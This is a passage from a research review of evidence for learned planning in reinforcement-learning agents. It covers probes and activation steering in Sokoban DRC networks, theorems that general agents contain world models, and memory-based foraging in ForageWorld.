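Standing still in Sokoban is much like a thought action because the network's hidden state changes while the board stays the same. Pacing in a loop has a similar effect. The theory suggests that training should preserve these delays when the extra computation improves later moves enough to justify the wait. It also suggests that the delays should become less useful as the agent improves, and the benefit of extra thinking time did eventually decline on medium-difficulty levels.

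Planning might not disappear altogether, for two reasons. First, the DRC's ticks happen between moves, so they don't delay reward, and discounting creates no pressure to remove them. Second, the proof assumes a policy can store the best action for every state. Bush and colleagues trained their Sokoban agent on 900,000 levels, each with a huge number of possible positions, and a small network can't store a separate answer for all of them. Working out a route may remain the best use of its limited capacity. Hanna and Corrado raise the general question of whether limited capacity makes thinking more useful, but leave it for future work.

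The Sokoban network started with random weights, and the theory doesn't explain where its first useful sub-policies came from. Perhaps it learned simple ways to push boxes on easy levels, helped by the reward for each box on a target, and later learned to choose between them. Testing this guess would mean examining the network very early in training.

### What competence at many goals requires

To plan, an agent also needs some knowledge of what its actions do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents competent at enough multi-step goals must have this knowledge, even if nobody gave them a model.

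The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. Its policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as entering the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

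Suppose that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)])

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. An agent that meets this standard for very deep goals must therefore have accurate knowledge, even if it often fails.

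In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. For example, suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent's first action commits it to the goal of the door opening either at most r times in ten pushes or more than r times. The chance of at most six openings is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An optimal agent will therefore choose "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. Someone who sees the agent switch at r = 7 can infer, without touching the door, that it opens about 70% of the time.

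Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next state without its choices revealing anything definite about the transition probabilities.

They tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. But the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

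### Why a model is not a plan

Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal, and the right action after every possible history, would satisfy the theorem. An observer could extract the transition probabilities by comparing entries, even though an agent using the table would only look up its actions.

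*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the full state, provided δ is below 1/2. In the proof for partly observed worlds, an optimal agent uses its first action to choose a bet and then moves at random. The agent has to know the odds to choose the bet, but it doesn't need a route to the door because the goal has no deadline and random movement will eventually lead it to try the door often enough.

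Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking time might make the result false. The result also fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state. For instance, if every state looks the same to the agent, it can be optimal at such goals without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

The original theorem doesn't cover most of the agents in this literature. A Sokoban player can't get a box out of a corner, so some states can't be reached from others. The player also has one fixed objective, not a wide range of goals supplied as inputs. HalfCheetah's positions and speeds are continuous, so it has infinitely many states. The theorem makes it plausible that varied, multi-step goals encourage an agent to learn what its actions do, but it doesn't establish whether the agent then plans.

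### Foraging from memory

Memory becomes more important when the agent sees only part of its world. Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied this in ForageWorld, a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares where the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Cows appear at fixed places, wander off and run out when eaten, so the agent has to leave and come back later. Each episode has a new layout.

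At each step, the agent earns 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. It gets no reward for exploring or for remembering where the cows were. The main agents used a recurrent network with 512 units and trained for three billion steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

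The trained agents began each episode by exploring in widening loops, much as ants and bees do when they search. They then returned to places where they had found food, often by direct routes. Their weights were frozen during these tests, so they must have used their hidden state to remember what they had found in the new layout.

Early in training, the agents mostly stayed near the start, but after about 20,000 iterations they abruptly began to travel further and to balance food and water better. In the standard set-up, the program was due to prune most of the network's weights at iteration 20,000, so learning alone may not explain the timing of this change.

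### Choosing where to eat

To study how agents chose between food patches, Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked back 50 steps from each time an agent ate. They used each patch's history to predict whether the agent would visit it. The statistical model covered 7,978 decisions by five agents.

| Feature of the patch | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Longer since the last visit | −0.60 |
| More cows seen there | 0.53 |
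| Larger errors in the agent's estimate of its position there | 0.09 |
| More encounters with predators | −0.09 |
| More eating there before | −0.08 |
| Longer time spent there | −0.06 |
| More drinking there before | 0.01 (not significant) |

A positive coefficient means the feature made a visit more likely. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and they slightly avoided those with predators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as using memory to weigh several objectives.

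The two strongest effects have simpler explanations. The model doesn't include the distance to each patch, and an agent is likely to be near a patch it has just visited. An agent that wandered around and ate whatever it met would also eat more often where there were more cows. Avoiding places with predators is better evidence of memory, but that effect is small.

The model also predicts the choices poorly. Its published fit implies that it typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers also chose the 50-step interval, so it doesn't show that the agents decided 50 steps ahead. Adding distance to the model would help, as would placing two patches equally far from the agent and changing its experience at one of them.

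### What the position target contributed

Besides learning from reward, the standard agents were trained to output their current position relative to where they had started, with the correct answer supplied. This target encourages the network to keep track of the agent's position, but it is not a plan label because it contains nothing about future positions.

These were the agents whose position a linear decoder could predict 50–100 steps ahead better than the average-displacement baseline. It could also decode where they had been 50–100 steps earlier. The decoder was trained on the first three-quarters of each episode and tested on the rest. It could decode position relative to the starting point, but not relative to the agent's own body. The groups of units that carried information about the past and the future were similar, but they overlapped less at longer intervals.

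Decoding fell to chance without the position target, so these results can't show that reward alone produced a representation of future positions. The patch analysis also depends partly on the target, because the agent's position errors come from that extra output.

However, the agents' movements changed little without the target, although they performed worse in large worlds but not in small ones. Exploring and returning to food can therefore emerge without this extra training. Agents trained without the target may still have stored locations in a form that a linear decoder couldn't read, or found their way back by recognising their surroundings.

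### Memory and network size

Agents without recurrence did much worse than the standard ones. They often got stuck in small loops and died far sooner. A network with 64 recurrent units also did much worse than one with 512. Pruning weights hurt the performance of a 128-unit network but not that of the 512-unit one.

These comparisons show that success in ForageWorld requires memory and a fairly large network, but not that the agent uses them for planning. Remembering where a cow is differs from deciding in advance to return to it, and if the agent lost that memory, we couldn't observe the decision.

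*HRM-Agent* (2025) tests memory more directly. It trains a recurrent reasoning network on changing mazes and compares a version that carries its reasoning state from one step to the next with one that starts afresh at each step. The paper also measures how the state settles when the maze has changed and when it hasn't. However, many changes did not affect the agent's route, which weakens any difference between the two conditions.

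### Fewer layers, fewer ticks

Bush and colleagues looked for plans in two other DRCs, one with a single layer that ran nine times before each move and one with nine layers that each ran once. Their main agent had three layers that each ran three times, so all three networks performed nine layer updates per move.

Both new agents trained for 100 million steps. The single-layer agent solved 84.9% of unseen levels, compared with 94.2% for the nine-layer agent. In both, probes could decode the future directions of the agent and the boxes much better from the hidden state than from the board, and these predictions improved with more thinking time. Changing the activations could steer both agents onto longer routes.

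A network can therefore learn this kind of plan without extra ticks between moves. The nine-layer agent took more moves to complete its plans, since it had only one tick per move, and it represented them clearly only in its later layers. The probes for the boxes were slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but steering worked much better in layer 6, so the best layer for reading a plan may not be the best one for changing it.

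Five extra steps of thinking time raised the number of medium levels solved by 5.3% for the nine-layer agent but only 0.8% for the single-layer one, even though its plans had 45 extra ticks in which to improve. A plan's arrows can become more accurate without the agent solving many more levels.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ticks. Each layer has its own weights, so the nine-layer network has about nine times as many recurrent weights as the single-layer one, which could explain why it played better. The main agent had also trained two and a half times as long as either network.

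### No memory, and a different game

Bush and colleagues examined a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. Probes for the boxes' future directions improved until about block 10, and probes for the agent's until about block 16. After that, both declined. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the agent should move.

Steering worked very well in the first block, even though the plan was more accurate in later blocks. The researchers had to make the change four times stronger than in their main experiments, which increases the risk of disrupting the network more generally. The decoded plan was complete by block 10 in only two of the four levels they show. The evidence that a network can form a plan without memory is therefore still preliminary.

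Bush and colleagues also trained a three-layer, three-tick DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little sign of the concept that had worked in Sokoban, which was the direction from which the agent would next enter each square at any later point in the episode. After trying alternatives, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps.

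The decoded paths often led to a pill that makes the ghosts edible or to a ghost the agent could eat, and they changed more than the plans in Sokoban did. A shorter planning horizon would make sense, because a chase is harder to predict than a box that moves only when pushed. But the researchers chose the 16-step window after their first idea had failed, and they didn't test whether changing the activations they decoded changed the agent's path. In a maze with few exits, a probe may also predict the next few squares from the agent's position and direction.

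### What researchers have varied

| Factor | Comparison | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier skills and thought actions | Agents with and without each, in a small grid | Together they speed up learning when rewards are rare |
| Memory | ForageWorld agents with and without recurrence | Memory improves survival |
| Network size | ForageWorld agents with 64, 128 and 512 units | The smallest network performs worse, and pruning harms the middle one |
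| Position target | ForageWorld agents with and without it | Decoding position requires it, but exploring and returning don't |
| Ticks and layers | DRCs with one layer and nine ticks, or the reverse | Both can form plans, but their numbers of weights also differ |
| Type of network | A DRC and a ResNet on Sokoban | Memory isn't necessary for forming a plan |
| Type of task | DRCs on Sokoban and Mini PacMan | The decodable concepts differ, but only the Sokoban plans have causal support |

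The first four are controlled comparisons. Only the test of the position target also examined what the network represented about the future, and that wasn't a test of planning. The last three looked for plans inside the networks but changed several things at once or relied on preliminary evidence. They give better evidence that a condition is unnecessary than of how much it helps.

Which features of the task encourage planning is mostly conjecture. Sokoban has irreversible mistakes, predictable moves, local rules and very many levels, and any of these might make planning worthwhile. Bush and colleagues leave the effects of network structure and environment dynamics to future work. One way to test the effect of irreversibility would be to train otherwise identical DRCs on a version of Sokoban in which the player can also pull boxes. If irreversible mistakes encourage planning, agents that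 can pull should have less accurate or less influential plans than agents that can only push, even on levels that both solve equally well.
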